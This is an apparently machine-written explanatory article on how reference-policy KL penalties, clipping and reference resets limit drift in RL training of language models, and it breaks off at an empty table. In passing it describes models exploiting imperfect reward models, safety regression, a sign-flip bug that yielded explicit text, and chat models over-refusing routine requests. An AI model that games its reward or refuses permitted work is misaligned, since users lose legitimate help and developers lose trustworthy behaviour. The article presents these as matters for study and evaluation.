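# What keeps an aligned language model from drifting when training has no reference policy

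## What does a reference policy do during training?

A reference policy is a frozen earlier copy of a language model that developers keep while they train the model further. It is usually used in reinforcement learning, where the training objective is the reward for good answers minus a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the frozen copy. Many recent recipes leave out that penalty, and some methods of training on human preferences never had one. Any protection for the model's general abilities and the safety behaviour it learned earlier must then come from something else. Judging what could replace the penalty requires knowing what it did and on which prompts.

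In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt $x$ and the action is a whole response $y$, so the policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

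### The stages of training

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and it gains most of its knowledge in this stage. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate given responses, so it answers a question where a model with only pretraining might continue with more text of the same kind. Safety training teaches the model to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It has no separate algorithm. Developers include refusals and careful answers in the SFT examples or reward them in the stage after SFT.

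That stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes its own responses, a scorer gives each one a numerical reward, and training updates the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two responses people would prefer. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the classic pipeline as SFT, then reward-model training, then RL, with a frozen copy of either the SFT model or the pretrained base model as the reference policy.

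RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for the sum of all primes below 20, where the program extracts the final number and returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs unit tests.

A common algorithm for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced. The model samples a group of answers to one prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. If all eight are correct,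 every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward on that prompt. Standard GRPO also includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

RL used to be a small last step in training. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 model that set the pattern for RLHF, used 60 petaflop/s-days for RL on top of 3,640 for pretraining, under 2%. DeepSeek's R1 used 147,000 GPU-hours for RL on a base model that had taken 2.8 million, about 5%, and Lambert reports that the share has kept growing. A longer RL stage gives a model more room to drift, which means to change its behaviour from its starting point, whether or not anyone wanted the change. Some drift is the purpose of training. Unwelcome kinds include forgetting, where training on a new task worsens performance on earlier ones, and safety regression, where harmful or otherwise unsafe answers increase after later training.

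### Measuring the distance between two policies

The penalty needs a measure of how far one policy is from another, and the standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A value of 0.69 nats means that responses drawn from $P$ are, on geometric average, twice as probable under $P$ as under $Q$.

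KL divergence depends on the order of $P$ and $Q$ because it averages over responses from whichever distribution comes first. The reference penalty uses reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which averages over the trained model's responses and is large when that model often produces text the starting model would rarely have produced. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the starting model's responses and is large when the trained model has nearly stopped producing some of them. The terms can be confusing because writers also use "forward" and "reverse" for the distance between the trained policy and an ideal target policy, as Lambert does when comparing SFT with RL.

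Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so training code estimates the divergence using responses the model has just sampled. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a token-level form, in which the penalty at each token is β times the current policy's log-probability minus the reference policy's. This difference can be negative for a single token, but its average over many samples approaches the true divergence, which is never negative.

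### The penalised objective and its solution

Written out, the objective is expected reward minus β times the divergence:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts, $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and β is a positive number that the developer sets. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, even when moving further away would earn more reward.

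If the policy could be any distribution at all, this problem would have an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives each response its probability under the reference policy, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward and divided by $Z(x)$, the sum of those products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. This policy is optimal because, for one prompt, the objective rearranges into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. Only the first term depends on π, and it is never above zero and reaches zero only when π equals $\pi^*$.

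*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets the formula as Bayesian inference, in which the reference policy is the prior, the exponential of the reward serves as the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. Under this interpretation, the reference policy and the reward together define the training goal, so removing the reference policy changes that goal.

Reward and β enter the solution only as a ratio, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A published β therefore means little without the scale of the rewards. The formula also describes the optimum, which a real run may not reach. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported the first large experiments with this objective on language models. For a small model with a known reward, it computed the best achievable reward at each KL distance.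 The trained policies still fell well short of that optimum after two million sampled continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap.

A small example shows what the penalty does and does not determine. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. Response A is wrong and earns reward 0, while B and C are correct and earn 1. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At β = 1, we multiply the probability of each correct response by $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so the three products are 0.5, 0.82 and 0.54. Dividing them by their sum, $Z = 1.86$, gives the second row below.

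| β | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (correct) | Expected reward | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0 | any share | the rest | 1 | 0.69 to 1.61 |

As β falls, the wrong answer becomes less likely. The probabilities of the two correct answers stay in a 3 to 2 ratio for every positive β, because their rewards are equal and only the reference policy distinguishes them. *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)* states the general rule that as β approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference supports.

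When β is exactly 0, the rule no longer applies. Always answering B, always answering C and any mixture of the two all earn an expected reward of 1, so the objective ranks them equally. With β = 0.1, the 0.6/0.4 mixture of B and C scores about 0.93 after the penalty, all B scores 0.88, and all C scores 0.84. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) refers to this effect when it lists making the optimization problem well-posed among the purposes of the penalty. The difference between B and C can matter to a user. B might be a clear derivation and C a correct answer that switches between languages, but a program that checks only the final number rewards them equally. Without a penalty, the training process determines which of these policies a run reaches.

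The example also shows that KL is asymmetric. At β = 0.1 the reverse divergence is only 0.69 nats, while the forward divergence is about 4.3, because the trained model has almost stopped giving an answer that the starting model gave half the time. A reverse penalty can stay small while a model abandons old behaviour, as long as what it writes instead was already fairly likely under the starting model. Losing the old behaviour does no harm here because it was a wrong answer, but the penalty would have been just as small if the model had lost a cautious reply that the reward did not value.

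### What its designers wanted from the penalty

Learned reward models rarely produce exact ties, so with them a missing penalty usually causes a different problem. If a small error makes the reward model score C at 1.01 in the example, the unique optimum at β = 0 is to answer C every time. At β = 0.1, the share of C rises only from 0.40 to 0.42. The penalty thus keeps small reward errors from determining the whole distribution. Large errors can still distort it heavily, because the factor that multiplies each reference probability grows exponentially with the reward.

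Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier to score the results. Without the penalty, the model reached a score equivalent to 99.97% positive but wrote gibberish. Every sample they printed was the same string of repeated adverbs, regardless of the story it was supposed to continue. They gave three purposes for the penalty. It keeps the model's outputs varied, it keeps them in the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful, and it keeps the text coherent and on topic, which the reward didn't cover because the human raters judged only style.

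The first of those purposes can be separated from the others because the penalty splits exactly into two parts. One is a bonus for entropy, or spreading probability over many responses, and the other is a bonus for writing text to which the reference policy assigns high probability. Ziegler and colleagues also tried an entropy bonus by itself. It made the gibberish more varied but did not restore fluency in this experiment.

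A fixed β penalizes distance from the starting model but does not cap it. Runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances, so for some experiments the team adjusted β during training to reach a target distance of 10 nats for the sentiment task and 6 for vivid description.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, kept the first two purposes and tested how well the penalty protected against an imperfect reward. They trained summarisation policies at a range of β values and had people compare the results with human-written summaries. With light optimisation, the summaries improved. With more, people liked them less even though the reward model predicted they would like them more, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference. The penalty therefore limits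 exploitation of the reward model, but someone still has to decide how far to optimise. This is much less of a concern when a program checks the answer, although a checker can also miss things that matter.

Neither team lists preserving the model's other abilities as a purpose. That purpose appears in later work such as *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), which names both mitigating reward hacking and preserving prior knowledge. Early evidence that a reference policy preserves prior knowledge is mixed. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI's researchers put a per-token penalty on departures from the SFT model and still found a drop on several public language benchmarks, which they called an "alignment tax". Raising β cut the reward considerably and never fully restored scores on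 DROP and SQuADv2, two reading-comprehension tests. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the RL updates worked better, and one setting of the mix reversed both losses with little reduction in reward. The team also tried the original GPT-3 as the reference and got similar results, which counts against the explanation that the SFT model was the wrong anchor because it had already lost some skill.

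Alibaba had better results with the penalty. Its *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes RLHF with β at 0.04 and finds the penalty strong enough to counteract the alignment tax on benchmarks of common sense and reading comprehension. This finding applies to one particular reward model and excludes benchmarks that are strictly about code or mathematics. The developers also mixed in pretraining data.

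One likely reason the protection is weak is that both expectations in the objective are taken over $\mathcal{D}$, the prompts in the training set, so the penalty measures changes only in the model's answers to those prompts. InstructGPT's prompts came from OpenAI's customers and were mostly requests to write or brainstorm; classification and question answering made up about 18% of them. The same weights produce the answers to every prompt, so an update that improves answers inside $\mathcal{D}$ also changes answers outside it, and the penalty doesn't directly measure those outside changes. An RLVR run on mathematics problems may include no requests for help with a weapon or a fraud. If the model's refusals weakened during such a run, the penalty would reflect this only to the extent that the same change also appeared in the answers to mathematics problems.

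Training can damage a model's abilities outside the training prompts, but it doesn't always. According to Lambert, Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, kept its abilities across a broad set of tasks after RL on mathematics prompts alone. Whether distance from the reference policy on the training prompts predicts losses elsewhere has to be tested, because it can't be derived from the formula.

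### Abilities and safety behaviour are separate risks

General abilities are the easier of the two to measure. Before and after training, evaluators test the model on benchmarks the training did not target, such as MMLU for broad knowledge or SWE-bench for software repair, and measure forgetting as the drop in score. The two runs have to use the same prompts and settings, or part of the difference will come from changes in the test setup.

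Safety behaviour needs its own tests, because a model can keep all its skills but stop refusing harmful requests. Evaluators usually measure the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully, as judged by people or an automatic classifier. A model that refuses everything would score well on this measure, so evaluators also count refusals of innocent requests. Lambert recalls chat models from 2023 that refused to explain how to "kill" a process on Linux, treating a routine command as violence.

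Even with good tests, a safety score can mislead. OpenAI's researchers at first asked labellers whether InstructGPT's outputs were potentially harmful, but stopped because the labellers had to guess too much about how someone would use the text. They turned to narrower proxies, including toxicity on a standard set of prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the SFT model was the least toxic of all their models, less toxic even than the RL-trained model that the penalty had kept close to it. But people also liked the SFT model's outputs least in that test, and the researchers suspected that it was writing very short or degenerate replies. InstructGPT itself was less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, about as toxic when the prompt gave no such instruction, and much more toxic when the prompt asked for toxic text, because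 it had become better at following instructions.

A bug in the work of Ziegler and colleagues separates the two risks more clearly. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced nonsense. But it also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model sought the lowest human ratings while the penalty still kept its text close to that of the reference, in natural language. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers found out only after the run had finished. Because the text was fluent, the model could well have passed a test of language ability alone.

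## Why do many recipes drop the reference penalty, and what limits remain?

In RLHF, the RL stage made fairly small changes to how a finished model answered. In early 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, many developers began using RL to make a larger change, teaching a model to write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. Several of them decided that a penalty for moving away from the starting model hindered this.

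### Arguments for dropping it

The best-known argument for dropping the reference penalty comes from *DAPO*, a training recipe published by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University in March 2025. *DAPO* argues that the penalty suits RLHF, which aims to align a model without moving it far from where it started, but is unnecessary when training long reasoning, because the model can move a long way from its start. A model may well have to change a lot in how it solves mathematics problems, but it doesn't follow that its other changes are harmless. The penalty limits both wanted and unwanted drift, so removing it allows more of both.

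DAPO took Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, to 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The same team got 30% with ordinary GRPO, and DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same base model. The team attributes the gain from 30% to 50% to five changes, which concern overlong answers, clipping, how the loss is averaged and the choice of prompts. Removing the penalty isn't one of them, so the result shows that a run can succeed without the penalty, but not that dropping it helped.

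*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO, gives a better reason for dropping the penalty. When a reward model does the scoring, the penalty is there to keep the policy where the scores are reliable. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one stays just as accurate as the policy moves, so it doesn't need that protection. Dropping the penalty also saves memory and computation, because the reference is a second full copy of the model and has to process every sampled response. For a model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each, the copy takes 64 GB.

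The French AI company Mistral reports in *Magistral* (2025), its paper on its first reasoning models, that the policy diverged substantially under GRPO even with the penalty, and that the compute for the reference copy was therefore unjustified.

A correct checker doesn't serve the penalty's other purposes, though. When Mistral's team trained on mathematics and code without any language constraint, the model often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words in one output. This is the tied-rewards problem from the three-response example in the previous section. Mistral solved it by translating 10% of its English problems into six other languages and adding 0.1 to the reward when the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. This kind of fix works only when someone has noticed the change and can score it.

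Other teams found that the penalty held back learning. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, the Skywork-OR1 team tried the penalty on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model's divergence from the reference fell quickly towards zero and its AIME score stopped improving, so they trained without the penalty. The survey also cites Open-Reasoner-Zero, whose team found that the penalty limited how long responses grew. But longer responses aren't always better. In *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), a study of machine translation, responses grew longer without the penalty, but most of the improvement in translation quality came before responses lengthened.

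### What published recipes do

By the end of 2025, leaving out the penalty was common practice, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models. The team saw no over-optimisation or instability as a result. Other developers used a weaker penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different strengths, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. NVIDIA kept a very small one in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues. Smaller projects in 2026 still differ. *DeepTool*, which trains models to reason while using tools, sets β to zero. *ReviewGuard*, which trains a model to assist with peer review, sets it to 0.1 and keeps the reference frozen specifically to preserve base capabilities.

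| Recipe | RL starts from | Reference penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *DAPO*, March 2025 | Base model | None |
| Dr. GRPO, March 2025 | Base models | None |
| *Magistral*, June 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | None |
| *Scaling Up RL*, July 2025 | Small distilled reasoning model | β = 0.0001, with periodic resets of the reference |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, December 2025 | Model trained on specialist models' outputs | Varies by domain; can be weak or absent for mathematics |
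| *Olmo 3*, December 2025 | Model after SFT and preference training | None |
| *DeepTool*, May 2026 | SFT model | None (β = 0) |
| *ReviewGuard*, June 2026 | Specialised reviewing model | β = 0.1, frozen reference |

An algorithm's name doesn't show whether a run used the penalty. GRPO appears in the table both with and without it. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), from Alibaba's Qwen team, clips updates differently from GRPO, as *EPIC* (2026) describes, but that choice is separate from β. A printed formula can also be misleading. The objective in *DeepTool* includes the KL term, and only the list of settings shows that its coefficient is 0.0.

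DeepSeek's next model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), is harder to classify. DeepSeek trained separate specialists with GRPO and says only that the settings were closely aligned with its earlier work. It then replaced the final mixed RL stage with on-policy distillation, in which one student model writes responses and learns to match the specialists' probabilities on them. The loss is a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences from more than ten specialists. This ties the student to other models, but those models are also newly trained, so the target would lack any safety behaviour they lost during that training.

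OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the RL objectives of their strongest models, so we can't tell whether they use a reference penalty. In 2025, the DAPO team complained that OpenAI's announcement of o1 and DeepSeek's report on R1 concealed key training details. The account of current practice below therefore comes from open recipes.

*Olmo 3* includes results from an unusually long run without the penalty. The Allen Institute released its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after 750 RL steps, then continued the same run to 2,300.

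| Test | Before RL | 750 steps | 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval (chat quality) | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety tests | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

Broad knowledge held up, and the safety score rose by 18 points. Chat quality (AlpacaEval) and recall of facts (PopQA) fell by much more than the usual variation between evaluation runs, which the team puts at about 1.2 and 0.2 points respectively. These results are evidence that a long run without a reference doesn't have to damage safety. The team ran no parallel version with a penalty, so we can't tell whether one would have prevented the declines. The training data also covered mathematics, code, instruction following and general conversation,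 so a run on mathematics alone could turn out differently.

### Arguments for keeping it

The NVIDIA team responds that DAPO's argument for letting the model move freely often applies to base models that have had no SFT, whereas the team's own run began from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that could already write coherent long reasoning. This distinction is reasonable, but other developers haven't followed it. The Allen Institute dropped the penalty after both SFT and preference training, and Skywork-OR1's developers dropped it on a larger model from the same distilled family.

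NVIDIA's main worry was entropy collapse, in which the model settles early on a narrow set of outputs. GRPO then stalls because it learns by comparing answers, and the answers are almost identical. The team compared plain GRPO at β = 0 with three remedies: a penalty at β = 0.0001, DAPO's wider clipping range and an adaptive entropy bonus. Under plain GRPO, entropy dropped sharply and stayed low. Each remedy helped somewhat, and the final recipe combined the penalty with the wider clipping. That recipe raised average scores by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The penalty's share of those gains is unknown because the published comparison reports entropy but not benchmark scores.

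A coefficient of 0.0001 is also too small to anchor a model strongly. By the formula in the previous section, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the better answer by $e^{10{,}000}$ at the optimum. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the formula applies only roughly, but a penalty this weak won't keep a model near its starting point when moving away consistently raises the reward. It can still have an effect where rewards are tied or noisy. That may be why such a small value was enough in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), where training easily collapsed without the penalty and β = 0.0001 prevented it. The paper suggests that the collapse may be specific to visual-spatial problems.

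*APO* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also tested abilities outside the training task. The team used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small Alibaba model that takes images and text, with and without the penalty. They used 20,000 training problems and sampled eight answers to each. Without the penalty, the model learned faster on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, and scored higher at most steps. Its score later began to decline, while the penalised model kept improving slowly. The penalised model did consistently better on general multimodal benchmarks.

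| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | MathVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 57.8 | 35.0 |
| GRPO without the penalty | 64.1 | 38.9 |
| GRPO with the penalty | 60.5 | 37.5 |

The MathVista scores are probably from the best point of each run, because the run with the team's redesigned penalty scores 66.1 here, which the team also reports as that run's peak. If so, a developer who stopped the unpenalised run at its peak would have kept a lead of 3.6 points in mathematics and avoided the later decline. The penalty also didn't protect every existing skill. On MathVista's statistical questions, the model scored 73.8 before RL, 78.1 after RL without the penalty and 69.4 after RL with it.

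Hong and colleagues attribute the late decline to forgetting as the policy moves away from the reference. Entropy collapse could produce a similar curve, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The result on general benchmarks is more relevant to unwanted drift, but it comes from a single 3-billion-parameter model, and the team shows the gap only in a chart. It is a good reason to test general abilities after an unpenalised run, but it doesn't show how large the loss would be in a model of 32 billion parameters or more.

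Some of these comparisons may also have used a faulty penalty. In RLHF, developers usually subtract the penalty from the reward. GRPO adds it directly to the loss, as Lambert notes, so training differentiates the estimate of the divergence itself. The common estimate for one token is

$$u-\log u-1,\qquad u=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy. For tokens sampled from that policy, the estimate has the correct average but the wrong gradient. Suppose a token had probability 0.5 under the reference and now has 0.001, so that $u$ is 500. The estimate pushes the token's log-probability back up with a weight of $u-1$, or 499, when the correct weight is $\log u$, about 6.2. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) calls implementations of this kind a bug.

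DeepSeek fixed the problem in *DeepSeek-V3.2* by multiplying the estimate by the ratio of the current policy to the policy that sampled the token. The paper reports that the uncorrected version produces noisy updates, which accumulate and make training unstable. NVIDIA's recipe uses the uncorrected formula, and its team found that the KL term could dominate the loss late in training despite its tiny coefficient. The faulty gradient may be partly why, but the team didn't test this.

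### What still limits movement when β is 0

With β at zero, nothing in the objective refers to the starting model. Other parts of the training process still slow the policy down, and clipping is the one that developers most often mention. After sampling a batch of answers, the training program usually makes several updates from it. Clipping compares the current policy with $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the policy that sampled the batch. For each token $y_t$ with advantage $A$, the objective is

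$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{high}})\,A\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability rises above $1+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{high}}$ times its old value, and one with a negative advantage stops once its probability falls below $1-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{low}}$ times its old value. DAPO sets $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{low}}$ to 0.2 and raises $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{high}}$ from the usual 0.2 to 0.28, so that unlikely tokens have more room to grow. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then reach about 0.0128 before it is clipped.

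The updated policy becomes the new $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ and generates the next batch, so the same token's probability can grow by another 28%. At that rate it passes 0.9 after 19 batches. A token that starts at 0.9 and loses 20% of its probability per batch falls below one in a million after 62. A run of 2,300 steps is many times longer than either change needs. Clipping therefore limits how fast the policy changes, but the total change it allows grows with the length of the run.

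Even within one batch, clipping limits drift only loosely. It removes a token's own contribution after the token's ratio crosses the boundary, but updates for other tokens change the same weights and can push that ratio further. Every ratio is 1 at the first update from a batch, so clipping can't affect that update, and it has no effect when there is only one update per batch. DAPO makes 16 updates per batch and NVIDIA makes four, so clipping can affect the later ones. *DeepTool* describes clipping as a way to prevent excessive deviation from the reference policy, but the simplified objective it gives for one update per batch contains no clipping.

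Variants of clipping also compare the current policy with the last sampling policy. GSPO clips the geometric mean of the token ratios across a response, which limits the average change per token, so a long response can change more in total than a short one. DeepSeek adds a rule that discards a response with a negative advantage if the policy has moved too far from the one that sampled it. Both methods can stabilise training, but neither compares the policy with the starting model. Like the reference penalty, they also measure change only on the training prompts.

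The learning rate limits how far the weights move, so it affects behaviour on every prompt. DAPO uses $10^{-6}$, while DeepSeek pretrained the smaller version of V4 at a peak rate of $2.7\times10^{-4}$, 270 times higher. With AdamW, the optimizer that DAPO uses, a weight rarely moves by much more than the learning rate in one update. Ten thousand updates could then move it by about 0.01 if they all pushed in the same direction. A low rate slows unwanted drift, but it also slows useful learning and never moves the model back toward its starting point. The size of a change in the weights is also a poor guide to its effect on behaviour, because a small change in some directions can matter more than a large change in others.

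As a model trained with GRPO masters its training set, more prompts give an advantage of zero, so the updates should shrink, which limits drift. DAPO deliberately removes this limit. Its dynamic sampling discards prompts where all answers are right or all are wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of prompts with both right and wrong answers. This speeds up learning, but it also keeps the policy changing late in the run.

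A short run limits the total change to the policy because it makes fewer updates, but many runs are short for reasons unrelated to drift. The Allen Institute stopped at 2,300 steps because it had run out of compute, and noted that performance was still rising. With early stopping, developers deliberately limit drift by testing the model during training and keeping the version from before a chosen score declines. This would have helped in the unpenalised run by Hong and colleagues, where the decline appeared on the mathematics test they were following. But it doesn't protect abilities that nobody tests, which may already have declined by the time the mathematics score peaks.

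Low-rank adapters restrict the form of the weight change. The developer freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it, giving $W+BA$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The change can act along at most 16 directions. Rank doesn't limit the size of the change, however, because the values in $B$ can grow as large as training requires. The adapter also applies to every prompt, so training on mathematics can still alter the model's refusals. Its strongest protection is that the original weights don't change, so a developer can recover the starting model exactly by removing the adapter, but this also removes the new skill.

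The choice of training prompts can limit drift more directly. In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used RL with no reference term in the objective to make reasoning models safer. They added 3,000 mathematics problems to the safety prompts to preserve general reasoning. DeepSeek similarly merged reasoning, agent and human-alignment training into one RL stage for V3.2, to avoid the forgetting that often comes with separate stages. Mixing works by rewarding the old ability along with the new one, so developers have to know which abilities they want to keep and have a way to score them.

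### References that move

Some recipes keep the penalty but update the reference model. NVIDIA's team found that a fixed reference eventually held back useful learning, so they periodically replaced it with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimizer. They trained in eight successive runs and usually reset when validation scores fell or stopped improving. When they extended the first run without a reset, the score on Codeforces, a set of programming problems, dropped sharply. After a reset, training recovered and scores kept rising. Since each reset changed both the reference and the optimizer's state, the recovery can't be credited to the new reference alone. Some later runs also changed the data, the reward or the number of samples.

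In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) use a reward that favours shorter reasoning. They warn that a policy that changes too quickly can learn to stop early and forget how to reason, so they penalise divergence from a reference that they refresh to the current policy after a fixed number of steps. They say this keeps updates small and prevents any single large drift. They chose the refresh interval and β for the best accuracy on the task, not to preserve anything else.

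A sequence of small drifts remains possible, and the formula from the previous section shows how they add up. Suppose training reaches the optimum before each reset. The first stage multiplies the starting probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and the second multiplies the result by the same factor again. After $K$ stages with the same reward and β,

$$\pi_K(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{K\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

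where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. This is the optimum for a single frozen reference with a penalty of $\beta/K$. In the three-response example, one stage at β = 1 lowers the wrong answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.27. Three stages bring it to 0.05, and ten bring it to 0.00005, the same as one stage at β = 0.1. Each reset weakens the tie to the original model, and enough of them make it negligible.

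The weakness is milder with resets than with clipping, because the penalty counts all movement since the last reset and keeps pulling the policy back, while clipping starts again with every batch. Real training also has side effects that the reward does not encourage, and the formula leaves these out. A frozen reference keeps opposing them on the training prompts, but a reset makes them part of the new reference, which then helps preserve the damage. NVIDIA's team monitored five tests during training, covering mathematics, programming, science questions, instruction following and a logic puzzle. None measured safety, so if the model had begun to refuse fewer harmful requests before a reset, the team would have copied that change into the next reference without noticing.

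## Does learning from its own outputs keep a model near its starting point?

Clipping, low learning rates and moving references limit how fast a model changes, but none of them keeps it near its starting point. RL might do so in another way, because the model learns from responses it has just generated, known as on-policy data. In SFT, it learns from a fixed set of responses, usually written by people or a stronger model. A model mostly samples responses that are already likely under its current policy, so RL may improve it by shifting probability among those responses, while SFT can pull it toward responses it would almost never have produced. If learning from on-policy data does keep the model near its starting point, this is a form of implicit regularization, a constraint that comes from the training process without an added term in the objective.

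### RL against supervised fine-tuning

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small Alibaba chat model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They trained one group of models with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL term. They trained the other with SFT on the same prompts, using correct solutions from DeepSeek's R1 in mathematics and OpenAI's GPT-4o in chemistry. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, broad knowledge, instruction following and programming.

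A method that learns little will also forget little, so the team trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best retention each method achieved at each level of new skill. The RL models improved while their scores on the old benchmarks hardly moved. The SFT models lost old abilities as they improved. In mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp loss, while in chemistry and tool use the loss came mostly at high accuracy on the new task. The paper presents these results as fitted curves without a table of scores, so the pattern is clearer than its exact size. SFT on 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model showed the same trade-off on the chemistry task.

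The team also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in a simulator. They then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. The model again retained more of its earlier ability when trained with RL than with SFT.

A low learning rate doesn't explain the gap. The RL runs on language models used rates from $10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$, at least ten times DAPO's, and the SFT runs used $10^{-5}$ to $9\times10^{-5}$.

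Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a similar comparison on larger models and published the scores. They trained four chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 2.5. Each run used one of three tasks: IFEval, where a program checks whether the model followed instructions; MMLU; or Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The SFT runs imitated correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In the table, the gain is the improvement on the training task, and the drop is the average loss on the other tasks (negative if they improved), both in percentage points. REINFORCE is an older and simpler RL algorithm, which they ran without GRPO's advantage calculation.

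| Model and method | IFEval gain | MMLU gain | Countdown gain | IFEval drop | MMLU drop | Countdown drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
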